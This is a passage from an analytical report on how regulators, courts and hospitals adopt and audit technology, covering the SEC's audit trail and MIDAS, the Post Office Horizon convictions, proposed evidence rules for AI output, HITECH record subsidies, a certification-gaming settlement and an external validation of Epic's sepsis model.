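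Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data straight to the SEC or a body it chose. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), 29 exchanges and associations would hand over control, and FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and SIFMA favoured public funding earlier in the year. Public funding would end the argument between exchanges and brokers but tie the trail to the slow federal budget cycle.

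The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two firms' clocks could be 100 milliseconds apart, a long time in automated trading. The identifiers show the sequence of steps within one order, but the trail might list unrelated orders in the wrong sequence if they arrive at two firms 20 milliseconds apart.

Even so, the SEC said in its March order that it and the exchanges currently rely on the trail to oversee the markets, and FINRA (2026) called the trail's role essential in a letter to the SEC.

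### Why buying was faster than building

The two projects began within five weeks of each other, which makes them easy to compare.

| | MIDAS | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Contract awarded June 2012 | Rule adopted July 2012 |
| In service | 2013 | Reported complete July 2024 |
| Cost | $2.5 million for the first contract | Over $248 million budgeted for 2025 alone |
| Source of data | Feeds that exchanges already sold | New reports from exchanges and brokers |
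| Who had to agree | The SEC and one supplier | The SEC, FINRA and competing exchanges |
| Can follow one customer across brokers | No | Yes |
| Covers futures | Yes | No |

MIDAS and the audit trail differed more in their data than in who built them. Contractors built both, and one of the trail's contractors came from the same corporate family as the supplier of MIDAS, so the two projects don't show that regulators should buy technology and never build it. The SEC could buy MIDAS because the data feeds already existed and using them required only an ordinary contract. No vendor sold a record that linked every order to a customer. To create one, the SEC had to impose new duties on thousands of firms, which had good reasons to argue about cost, privacy and who would be in charge.

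Tradeworx and the exchanges also had different incentives. Tradeworx earned money by delivering, while the exchanges were paying for a system that would be used to police them and their customers. Until 2020, the exchanges lost little by being late.

The last row of the table shows a limit of the trail that better technology does not remove, because it comes from the boundary between two regulators. According to the 2010 report, the crash began with E-mini futures, which are outside the trail because the CFTC oversees them. If the same thing happened tomorrow, the SEC could use the trail to follow the damage through shares and options, but would have to look elsewhere for the trade that set it off.

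### How far financial authorities have adopted AI

MIDAS and the audit trail are supervisory technology, software that an overseer uses to collect data, find breaches or choose whom to inspect. Many financial authorities are now trying to add AI to such software. The best available comparison between these authorities and the firms they oversee is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), published in April. It comes close to the test proposed earlier, which was to ask overseers and deployers the same questions.

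The researchers ran three online surveys between October 2025 and January 2026 and received answers from 628 organisations: 203 fintechs (young technology-based financial companies), 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers, 146 companies that sell AI to the industry, and 130 central banks and other authorities. Each organisation rated its own stage of AI adoption, and the researchers counted the top two stages, "Scaling" and "Transforming", as advanced.

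| Group | Advanced AI adoption |
|---|---|
| All financial firms | 40% |
| Fintechs | 47% |
| Traditional institutions | 30% |
| All authorities | 20% |
| Authorities in advanced economies | 33% |
| Authorities in emerging and developing economies | 10% |

Firms were twice as likely as authorities to be advanced adopters of AI. Among authorities, 33% were running pilots, and 48% were still exploring AI or not using it at all. The most common use of AI in supervision was watching markets for misconduct, which 31% had deployed or were piloting. The figure was 27% for checking banks' controls on money laundering and 25% for consumer protection.

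Nearly half of the authorities (46%) used no cloud services, which makes it harder to use the newest models or to rent a lot of computing power for a short time, as the SEC does with MIDAS. But avoiding the cloud doesn't prove that an authority is behind on technology. It may have good reasons to keep confidential bank data on its own machines, and 39% of traditional institutions also relied mainly on their own or local systems.

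The 20-point gap between authorities and firms is partly due to fintechs, which make up more than half of the firms in the sample and pull their average up. Authorities are ten points behind traditional institutions alone. If both groups were random samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so it is only suggestive. Authorities in advanced economies reported advanced adoption slightly more often than traditional institutions worldwide (33% against 30%).

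That last result deserves some caution too. Only 51 authorities in advanced economies took part, so a single authority moves the figure by two points, and even with random sampling the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets authorities in rich countries against banks in all countries. The result does show that late adoption is not simply part of being a regulator, since the gap between authorities in rich and poor countries, 33% against 10%, is larger than the gap between authorities and firms. The researchers suggest tighter budgets and scarcer talent as likely reasons, both of which money can at least reduce.

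### What self-reported adoption can show

All these figures are self-reported. "Scaling" may mean something quite different at a central bank with 3,000 employees than at a fintech with 20, which can give everyone an AI coding tool in a week. More than a third of the firms in the survey had 50 employees or fewer, and only 19 had more than 50,000, so the largest banks, whose failures would do the most damage, hardly affect the result.

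Some answers are hard to reconcile. Although 48% of authorities said they were at most exploring AI, 65% said they had internal workflows built on outside developers' AI models, slightly more than the 63% of firms. Either some authorities with working tools still described themselves as exploring AI, or fewer authorities answered the second question, and in both cases the stages are only a rough measure of adoption.

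Participation was voluntary, and the researchers warn that organisations more interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. If this bias was stronger among firms than among authorities, the survey exaggerates the gap between them. The invitations went out on LinkedIn and through partner organisations, including the World Bank and the Bank for International Settlements. An authority may answer a request from the World Bank out of courtesy, whereas a small firm probably answers because it has something to report. If the bias was equally strong in both groups, both figures would be too high, but the gap might be about right.

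Fifty-six of the firms surveyed operated in North America, but only two authorities from the region took part, so the survey is little help in judging the SEC or the US bank regulators. The SEC's record since 2010 is better evidence.

### Using AI or asking about it

In the same survey, only 24% of authorities did the much simpler work of collecting data on how the firms they oversee were adopting AI, and 43% did not plan to start within two years. Just 5% collected data on bias in firms' AI systems.

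An authority can do this without AI by sending each bank a questionnaire that asks which decisions its models make, who supplied them, when they last changed and how the bank tests them. Ten answers from each of 300 banks would fit in a spreadsheet. They might show that 180 banks use the same supplier's model to decide on loans, so one fault could affect most of the market. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority have run surveys of this kind since 2019.

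Cambridge researchers needed only an online form and four months to find that the top three cloud providers served more than 80% of the financial firms surveyed, and that 76% of firms used models from OpenAI. Authorities were more worried than firms about such concentration (43% against 28%), yet most of them were not collecting the data needed to judge how serious it was in their own country.

Data on bias are harder to get because they often don't exist. About two-thirds of firms were not monitoring their AI for bias or discrimination. US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about their race, with mortgages as the main exception, so a lender may be unable to calculate approval rates by race. An authority would have to order tests, such as the matched loan applications described earlier, or accept estimates. It would need legal power and a competent statistician, but it still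 wouldn't need to use AI itself.

On the other hand, a regulator that has never used a machine-learning model may not know which questions to ask about one, as Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity would predict. In the survey, 48% of authorities named a lack of AI training as an obstacle to their own adoption, and 47% named a lack of talent. The same shortages could explain why so few collect data. Researchers could test this by checking whether authorities with advanced adoption collect more data than authorities of similar size and wealth without it. If they do not, training staff to use AI tools is unlikely to make them better at asking about the tools other people use.

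The flash crash also shows that access to data is not enough if regulators cannot process the volume. In 2010 the exchanges' feeds were available, but the SEC had no system that could handle them. Bank regulators may face the same problem as banks hand more work to AI agents, each of which logs everything it does. Fifty-two per cent of the firms surveyed were already using or piloting such agents. An annual questionnaire would miss most of what the agents do, and nobody could read the logs by hand.

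For now, though, the failure to collect data seems the more serious weakness. An authority that doesn't know which banks use which models can't decide well what tools to buy or where to use them. Collecting the data is also cheaper, and an authority can start next month. The survey found that 79% of authorities considered it important or critical that firms be able to explain their models' decisions, but only half of firms had adopted methods for doing so. An authority could ask its own banks whether they have adopted such methods.

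In 2010 the SEC lacked two of the five audit requirements: tools, and access to evidence in a usable form. It lacked tools because it had been slow to adopt technology, and it largely fixed that by buying MIDAS. But no linked record of orders existed, so even a regulator quick to adopt technology would have lacked one. For banks' use of AI, the requirement most clearly missing is access to evidence, which most authorities lack because they have not asked for it.

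## Courts: late digital filing and the Post Office Horizon convictions

English courts tested software very badly when they convicted more than 900 Post Office branch managers on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. The same courts were slow to computerise, but the case is weaker evidence than it appears to be that a body cannot audit a technology it does not use. Judges seldom look for evidence that the parties have not brought, so a court can have excellent technology of its own and still be bad at testing what other people's software produces, or have poor technology and be good at testing it.

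### Two court systems, one late and one early

HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts of England and Wales, began a programme in 2016 to move its work from paper to shared digital systems. It planned to spend about £1.2 billion over four years. According to the National Audit Office, by 2018 it had extended the timetable to six years and planned to employ 5,000 fewer people, take 2.4 million cases a year out of physical courtrooms and save £265 million a year. It closed the programme in March 2025, after nine years.

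HMCTS spent its budget faster than it completed its projects. In June 2023 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that HMCTS had finished 24 of its 44 projects and had £120 million left for the remaining 45%. That was 9% of a budget that had grown to £1.3 billion.

One of the most troubled projects was the Common Platform, a digital case file that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and court staff share in criminal cases. HMCTS first tried it in Derbyshire in 2020 and had it in every criminal court by 2023. During the rollout, some court staff went on strike over it, and the National Audit Office reported that its faults and delays had added to their workload. HMCTS did better with services built around a standard form. People can now apply online for a divorce, for probate (authority to deal with a dead person's estate) or to recover a debt. The government said in 2018 that 95% fewer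 divorce applications were returned for mistakes with the online form than with the paper one.

The US federal courts started much earlier. They have offered electronic access to case records through PACER since 1988, and most began accepting electronic filings in the 2000s. That early start left them with a legacy system. In June 2025 Judge Michael Scudder, speaking for the judiciary, told Congress that the system was outdated and that cyber risks made it unsustainable. Two months later the judiciary announced tighter security after attacks on the system, and some courts told lawyers to file sealed documents on paper again. A "state-of-the-art" revamp of the electronic dockets was among the main topics when judiciary leaders met in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

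### AI in judges' chambers and lawyers' filings

Judges seem to be taking up AI faster than they took up electronic filing. UNESCO surveyed judges, prosecutors and other legal staff in 96 countries and reported in 2024 that 44% had used AI tools for work, though only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of US federal judges and reported their results in 2026. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, and roughly a fifth used one weekly or daily. Most of the sampled judges did not reply, so the true shares could be quite different. In England and Wales, judges have had Microsoft's Copilot on their official computers since 2025.

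Some courts have already issued orders containing AI errors. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that people in their chambers had used the AI tools ChatGPT and Perplexity to help draft orders that contained serious mistakes. Both judges had withdrawn the orders after lawyers pointed out the mistakes.

Far more invented citations come from lawyers and from people who represent themselves. In an early case in June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of such incidents, had recorded about 500 worldwide by November 2025 and more than 1,200 by spring 2026. The database misses inventions that no court noticed. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers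 checking more often.

A judge can catch an invented case without any AI. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side had cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. A clerk with a printed law library could have discovered this by looking them up.

When a court misses an invented case, it is probably because nobody looked it up. In Georgia, a trial judge signed a divorce order that one side's lawyer had drafted, and in 2025 the appeal court threw it out because it relied on cases that did not exist. Adopting software that checked every citation in every filing would help a busy court, but mostly by saving time.

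### How Horizon turned software faults into convictions

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. The developer was ICL, which belonged to the Japanese company Fujitsu and later took its name. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt.

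A software fault could create such a debt when no money was missing. In a well-documented example from 2015, which engineers named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, a branch manager tried to record the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not respond properly, so the manager pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. Its records then showed that £32,000 had arrived instead of £8,000, which produced an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

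Subpostmasters had to confirm their accounts at the end of each period to keep trading. Anyone who confirmed a figure that did not match the cash in the safe risked a charge of false accounting. Many pleaded guilty to that charge, hoping the Post Office would drop the more serious charge of theft. There is no trial after a guilty plea, so no jury examined Horizon in these cases.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence, according to the Law Gazette. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025) gives the same figure and compares it with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. On those numbers, convictions rose from about eight a year to more than 50.

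The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, as English law allows a company to do. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it had also deployed the system that produced the evidence. It had a strong incentive to believe Horizon was reliable, because every branch in the country depended on it.

### The presumption that the computer was right

Until 2000 a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer worked. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred the record unless "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or any fault had not affected the contents. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how this changed. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repeal. Parliament repealed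 the section in 1999, and from the following year courts presumed under common law that a computer had worked correctly unless somebody produced evidence that it might not have. If the defence did so, the prosecution had to prove that the computer had been working.

The Law Commission had some good reasons. It thought section 69 was a nuisance in ordinary cases and did little to expose real faults. It also thought most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from mistakes in the data people typed in. That may be true of a shop till, but it is a poor description of a network of thousands of branches, where a fault may appear only when a connection fails at the wrong moment and then leave an account that looks normal.

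A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. To obtain it, a defendant had to convince a court that the records were relevant, which was hard to do without identifying a particular fault from those same records. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that subpostmasters were not IT experts or forensic accountants, and describes rebuttal as "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive".

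Seema Misra got further than most defendants in challenging Horizon. At her 2010 trial over a shortfall of about £74,000, the defence had its own computer expert and had repeatedly asked for Horizon data. The judge let the trial go ahead although the defence had not received all of it, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to prison.

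In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that the engineer had known about faults in Horizon and had not disclosed them in evidence. The Post Office had a duty to tell the people convicted in its prosecutions, but they received Clarke's advice only in 2020, when they were already appealing.

### How a civil court found the faults

Lawyers began building a group claim against the Post Office in 2015, according to Computer Weekly, a trade magazine that had reported on Horizon since 2009. The 555 claimants, led by former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued in the High Court, where Mr Justice Fraser held a separate trial in 2019 on whether Horizon was reliable.

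The most important evidence was the Known Error Log, in which Fujitsu's support staff had recorded faults in Horizon and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log and at one stage questioned whether it was relevant. Once the claimants had the log and thousands of other support records, their expert, Jason Coyne, could trace how particular faults had changed particular branches' accounts.

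The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, took a much more favourable view of Horizon, but the two experts agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The records also showed that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely, without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

In December 2019 Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust", and compared the Post Office's position to a belief that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in May 2024, a very unusual step. The Act did not cover the benefits department's prosecutions of about 100 subpostmasters. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*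 (2026) reported in July that reviews of those cases were still delayed.

Finding the truth this way was expensive. The Post Office settled the group claim for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on the Horizon scandal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A subpostmaster accused of losing £20,000 could not have paid for an inquiry on that scale, and legal aid would not have covered it.

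### Would a fully digital court have acquitted?

If the court that tried Misra in 2010 had already owned everything HMCTS bought over the next 15 years, the prosecution would have sent the Horizon figures as searchable files, and the jury might have read them on screens. The files would still not have shown the bugs, because the evidence of those was in Fujitsu's log. The judge would have applied the same presumption, and most of the defendants who pleaded guilty in other courts would still have done so.

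Using software does not reliably make courts suspicious of it. In 2015 a lawyer noticed that the courts' own online form for divorcing couples' finances left out some debts when it calculated their wealth. The government found the error in 3,638 forms, about a tenth of those it checked. Ten years later, BBC News reported on a leaked internal review of a fault in case software at HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) that had hidden or lost documents. HMCTS had identified 609 benefit and child-support cases with possible problems, looked further into 109 of them, and concluded that the fault might have had a significant effect on one. It said it had found no evidence that any case had gone wrong as a result. The courts had full access to their own systems in both episodes, yet it was an outsider who found the error in the divorce form.

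The argument for digital courts is stronger for detecting patterns. England and Wales had several hundred courts in the 2000s, so nobody in a single courtroom could have seen Post Office convictions rise from eight a year to more than 50. If all the courts had kept their records in one searchable database, an analyst could have counted the Post Office's prosecutions and seen the jump soon after Horizon arrived.

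But somebody would have had to look, and no judge had that job. The Post Office also had an innocent explanation ready, that a better accounting system catches more thieves. A court would have needed the error log to choose between the two explanations. Modern AI might then have made a large difference, because it can search thousands of support records in a day and could have made Coyne's kind of analysis available to an ordinary defendant. It would not have helped a defendant who could not get the records.

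### English reform since the scandal

The government asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It was considering a rule for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output. The rule would not cover evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of what is on a mobile phone. This limit is practical, since almost every prosecution now includes digital evidence. But the distinction between generating and recording is not clear-cut, because a breathalyser calculates its reading with software and a phone report depends on a program that finds and decodes the data.

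Respondents have proposed much larger changes. Probable Futures, an academic research project, wants the prosecution and software developers to bear the burden of proving that a system is reliable. In an article for the Bar Council, the computer scientist Thimbleby acknowledges that the presumption speeds up litigation, but calls for a new system for regulating computers. Opponents of reform worry about delay. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, summarised their argument as saying that computer evidence is too pervasive for Parliament to change the law, and replied that its pervasiveness was a reason not to put it above the law (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

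Early in 2026 peers tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to change the rule. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from a law reform charity, supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. By March the discussion had moved to a more modest change, to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, complained that this would leave the presumption in place. Kidron asked how a defendant could show that a system had gone wrong "without having proper access to the system", which Misra had been unable to do. The bill became law on 8 May 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026).

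In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also common law, so the rules probably cannot change it either. They could still help considerably by making prosecutors disclose known faults early. According to the government's account, reported by DIGIT, the Post Office cases went wrong because of deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence.

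Simply restoring section 69 might not have prevented the convictions. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a witness familiar with a computer's ordinary operation could satisfy the section without being a computer expert. In that case a store detective had vouched for the tills. A Post Office manager could presumably have sincerely vouched for Horizon in the same way.

The courts may soon have better evidence on this. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, a program that ran on separate computers in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force. The government has agreed to compensate its users, and Beamish told peers in March that the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal, with the Post Office opposing the appeal. If the court finds that Capture led to wrongful convictions, that would show that section 69 failed to prevent them.

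### Proposed US Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

American rule-makers have been considering whether to put the burden on whoever offers the evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert witness already has to show that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But a police officer might run a photograph through facial recognition software and tell the jury whom it matched. The officer is not an expert and may not know how the software works, so it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies.

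Rule 707 would close that gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* sets out the first draft, which applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if those tests would have applied to a human witness who said the same thing. The draft exempted the output of basic scientific instruments. The judiciary agreed to publish it in June 2025, with only the Justice Department opposed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. The responsible committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records that the committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

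The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which support the proposed rule, told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics replied that there was no problem yet to solve, and others thought the rule would make matters worse. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and several commenters wanted an expert in every case. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows" a party to offer AI evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

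Roth probably has the stronger argument, since a rule that adds a test is unlikely to admit more evidence than no test at all. The critics' fear is more plausible in a weaker form, that lawyers would read the rule as an invitation to offer machine-generated evidence. Most commenters also thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and trial lawyers made the same complaint, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

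The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version covers only AI, requires notice to the other side, and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note lists what a judge should consider, including what records the system keeps, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the other side has had access to it.

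Those are good questions to ask about Horizon, but the new draft would probably not have required anyone to ask them. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, but Horizon mostly added up transactions. By narrowing the rule to meet one objection, the committee may have excluded ordinary software, which has produced the worst known failure.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead apply the hearsay rule to statements by AI, with exceptions for reliable ones. The rule generally bars witnesses from telling a jury what another person told them outside court. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit, which no current rule squarely prevents. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination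 and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Much would also depend on the exceptions, since the one for routine business records puts the burden on the opponent to show that a record is untrustworthy, which is close to the English presumption.

For now, federal courts have no such rule. The committee decided in May 2026 to consult technical experts before going further, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. By autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Utah's own Rule 707 has been in force since 6 March 2026 (Utah Courts, *Rules of Evidence*, 2026). In Ontario, a committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil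 procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

The federal committee is also holding back a draft rule on deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, because judges have seen so few disputes about them. Under the draft, a party who called a recording fake would first have to produce some evidence that it was, and the other side would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026, only 15 said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake.

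The survey cannot count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge mentioned a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI produced them. Better detection software may not solve the problem. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee in October that there would be no scientific method for detecting AI images in future. If that is right, courts will have to rely on where a file came from and who has handled it, as they long have with physical evidence.

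The courts in the Horizon trials had ample legal power, but they lacked access to the evidence of faults and often lacked the skill to see why it mattered. The Post Office controlled that evidence and had a strong incentive not to report the truth. The courts' slow adoption of technology did not cause these problems, although searchable national records might have exposed the rise in convictions years earlier.

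## Hospital software: subsidised adoption, certification and clinical prediction

In 2008 about one in ten American hospitals had even basic electronic record systems. By 2015 more than eight in ten did, largely because Congress subsidised them. Policy can evidently speed up adoption, but it is less clear that the hospitals adopting software, or the governments paying for it, can tell whether it works.

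### Payments for electronic records

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of the 2009 economic stimulus law, gave hospitals and doctors extra public money if they installed an electronic health record system and put it to "meaningful use", for example by sending prescriptions electronically. From 2015 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, cut its payments to those who had not done so. The American Hospital Association (2017) put the incentive programme at $27 billion.

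Some hospitals would have bought these systems anyway, so the rise after 2009 does not show by itself that the money worked. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, found a comparison group in the law itself. Short-term acute care hospitals could claim the payments, but others, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, could not. The researchers compared how fast the two groups adopted electronic records before and after the payments began. Their results appear in the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017):

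| Yearly rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records (percentage points) | 2008–10 | 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Not eligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

If eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up only as much as the others did, HITECH accounts for the remaining 7.8 points a year, or 39 points over five years. In Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, Adler-Milstein used this comparison to answer critics who thought hospitals would have bought the systems without help, and said the effect was especially strong among for-profit hospitals.

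That assumption is open to some doubt. On Rogers's S-curve, adoption speeds up in the early stages without any subsidy, and in 2010 the eligible hospitals were further along the curve than the ineligible ones, which had barely started. The true effect may therefore be smaller than 7.8 points. It could also be larger, because some ineligible hospitals probably bought systems that HITECH had made common. But diffusion alone seems unlikely to explain why the pace of adoption more than quadrupled just as the money arrived.

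HITECH is good evidence against a strong version of lockout. Hospitals, like regulators, have old systems, tight budgets and cautious staff, yet they changed within a few years once Congress offered them money and set a date for penalties. Congress made no comparable offer to the regulators that oversee hospitals, though, so HITECH probably widened the adoption gap in health care.

### Sixteen drug codes

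The government paid only for the use of certified software. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, to have a product certified, a developer had to attest that it met the health department's criteria and then pass tests by an independent certifier approved by the health department. The developer chose the certifier and paid the fees.

eClinicalWorks, a Massachusetts company, was one of the largest developers of health record software. Among other things, its product had to handle standard drug codes. A doctor's software and a pharmacy's software may use different names for the same drug, and a shared code removes the ambiguity. The proper way to meet the criterion was to connect the product to a complete database, so that it could retrieve the code for any drug. The Justice Department alleged that the company instead typed the 16 codes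 needed for the test directly into its software. The product gave the right answer for each of the 16, passed, and still could not do what the criterion required.

The government also alleged that in certain situations the software did not reliably record orders for scans or check whether two drugs were dangerous together. It said the software did not meet the requirements for moving patients' data to another company's product, which would have made it harder for a dissatisfied clinic to switch. It also alleged that the audit log, the record of who did what in the system, was inaccurate, so it would have been harder to work out later how a mistake had happened.

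Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City's government, discovered what the certifier had missed. He had come across problems while helping to introduce the product at the Rikers Island jail. In 2015 he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. He argued that doctors had claimed incentive payments for using certified software, and that the company had made those claims false by obtaining its certificate dishonestly. The government took over the case. In 2017 the company, three founders and three other employees agreed to pay $155 million, of which Delaney received about $30 million. The claims remained allegations, as no court determined liability.

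The company also had to accept five years of supervision. An outside organisation would assess its quality controls and report to the health department's inspector general twice a year, and customers could have their data moved to a competitor without a penalty. Ropes & Gray saw the case as a sign that the Justice Department wanted closer scrutiny of health record software in general. The Justice Department later settled similar allegations with two other developers, Greenway Health in 2019 and NextGen in 2023. It accused both of preparing special software for the certification test.

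### Tests that the developer can see in advance

In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, health IT expert Stanley Nachimson compared the case to Volkswagen's. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. eClinicalWorks knew the certification test questions in advance, so it did not need such software.

An examiner can make this trick much harder, with almost no extra work, by choosing the drugs on the day of the test. If the developer has typed in codes for 16 out of 5,000 drugs, testing a single drug chosen at random would expose the gap 99.7% of the time. Even a developer who had typed in 4,000 codes would pass a test of 16 random drugs less than 3% of the time, and connecting the database would have been easier than typing in that many. The criteria should stay public because developers have to know what to build, so only the particular questions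 need to be secret.

Random questions work less well for faults that appear only when certain drugs are combined. Five thousand drugs make about 12.5 million pairs, and a product might fail to warn about a few hundred of them. An examiner could test perhaps 200 pairs a day by hand, whereas a script could test them all. So modern tools would have helped the certifier check drug interactions, but not drug codes, for which any unannounced question would have been enough.

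The other way around the problem is to examine the product where people use it. Delaney worked with the software and noticed what a formal test had missed, which is some evidence for premise 2, that a body cannot audit a technology it does not use. But thousands of other people worked with the software too, and Delaney also had the skill to recognise a fault and, under the False Claims Act, a large financial reason to report it. The certifier, by contrast, was paid by the developers it tested.

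### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Once hospitals kept electronic records, developers could build models based on them. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of hospital record software, released one of the most widely used. It was meant to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment can save the patient. Every 15 minutes the model calculated a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record, and the hospital chose the score at which staff would receive an alert.

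Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. They measured the "area under the curve", which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but the figure at Michigan was 0.63.

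The model performed worse in practice than might be expected from that number. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays, or roughly 70 in every 1,000. Of those 70 patients, the model flagged 23 and missed 47. It also flagged about 158 patients who did not have sepsis.

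In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team explained that Epic had based its figures on sepsis cases identified from billing codes, which the researchers thought too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also treated antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by following their suspicions, but its warnings then come too late to be of much use.

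*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of results at other hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's own figures could therefore have been accurate for the hospitals where it tested the model but badly misleading for other customers.

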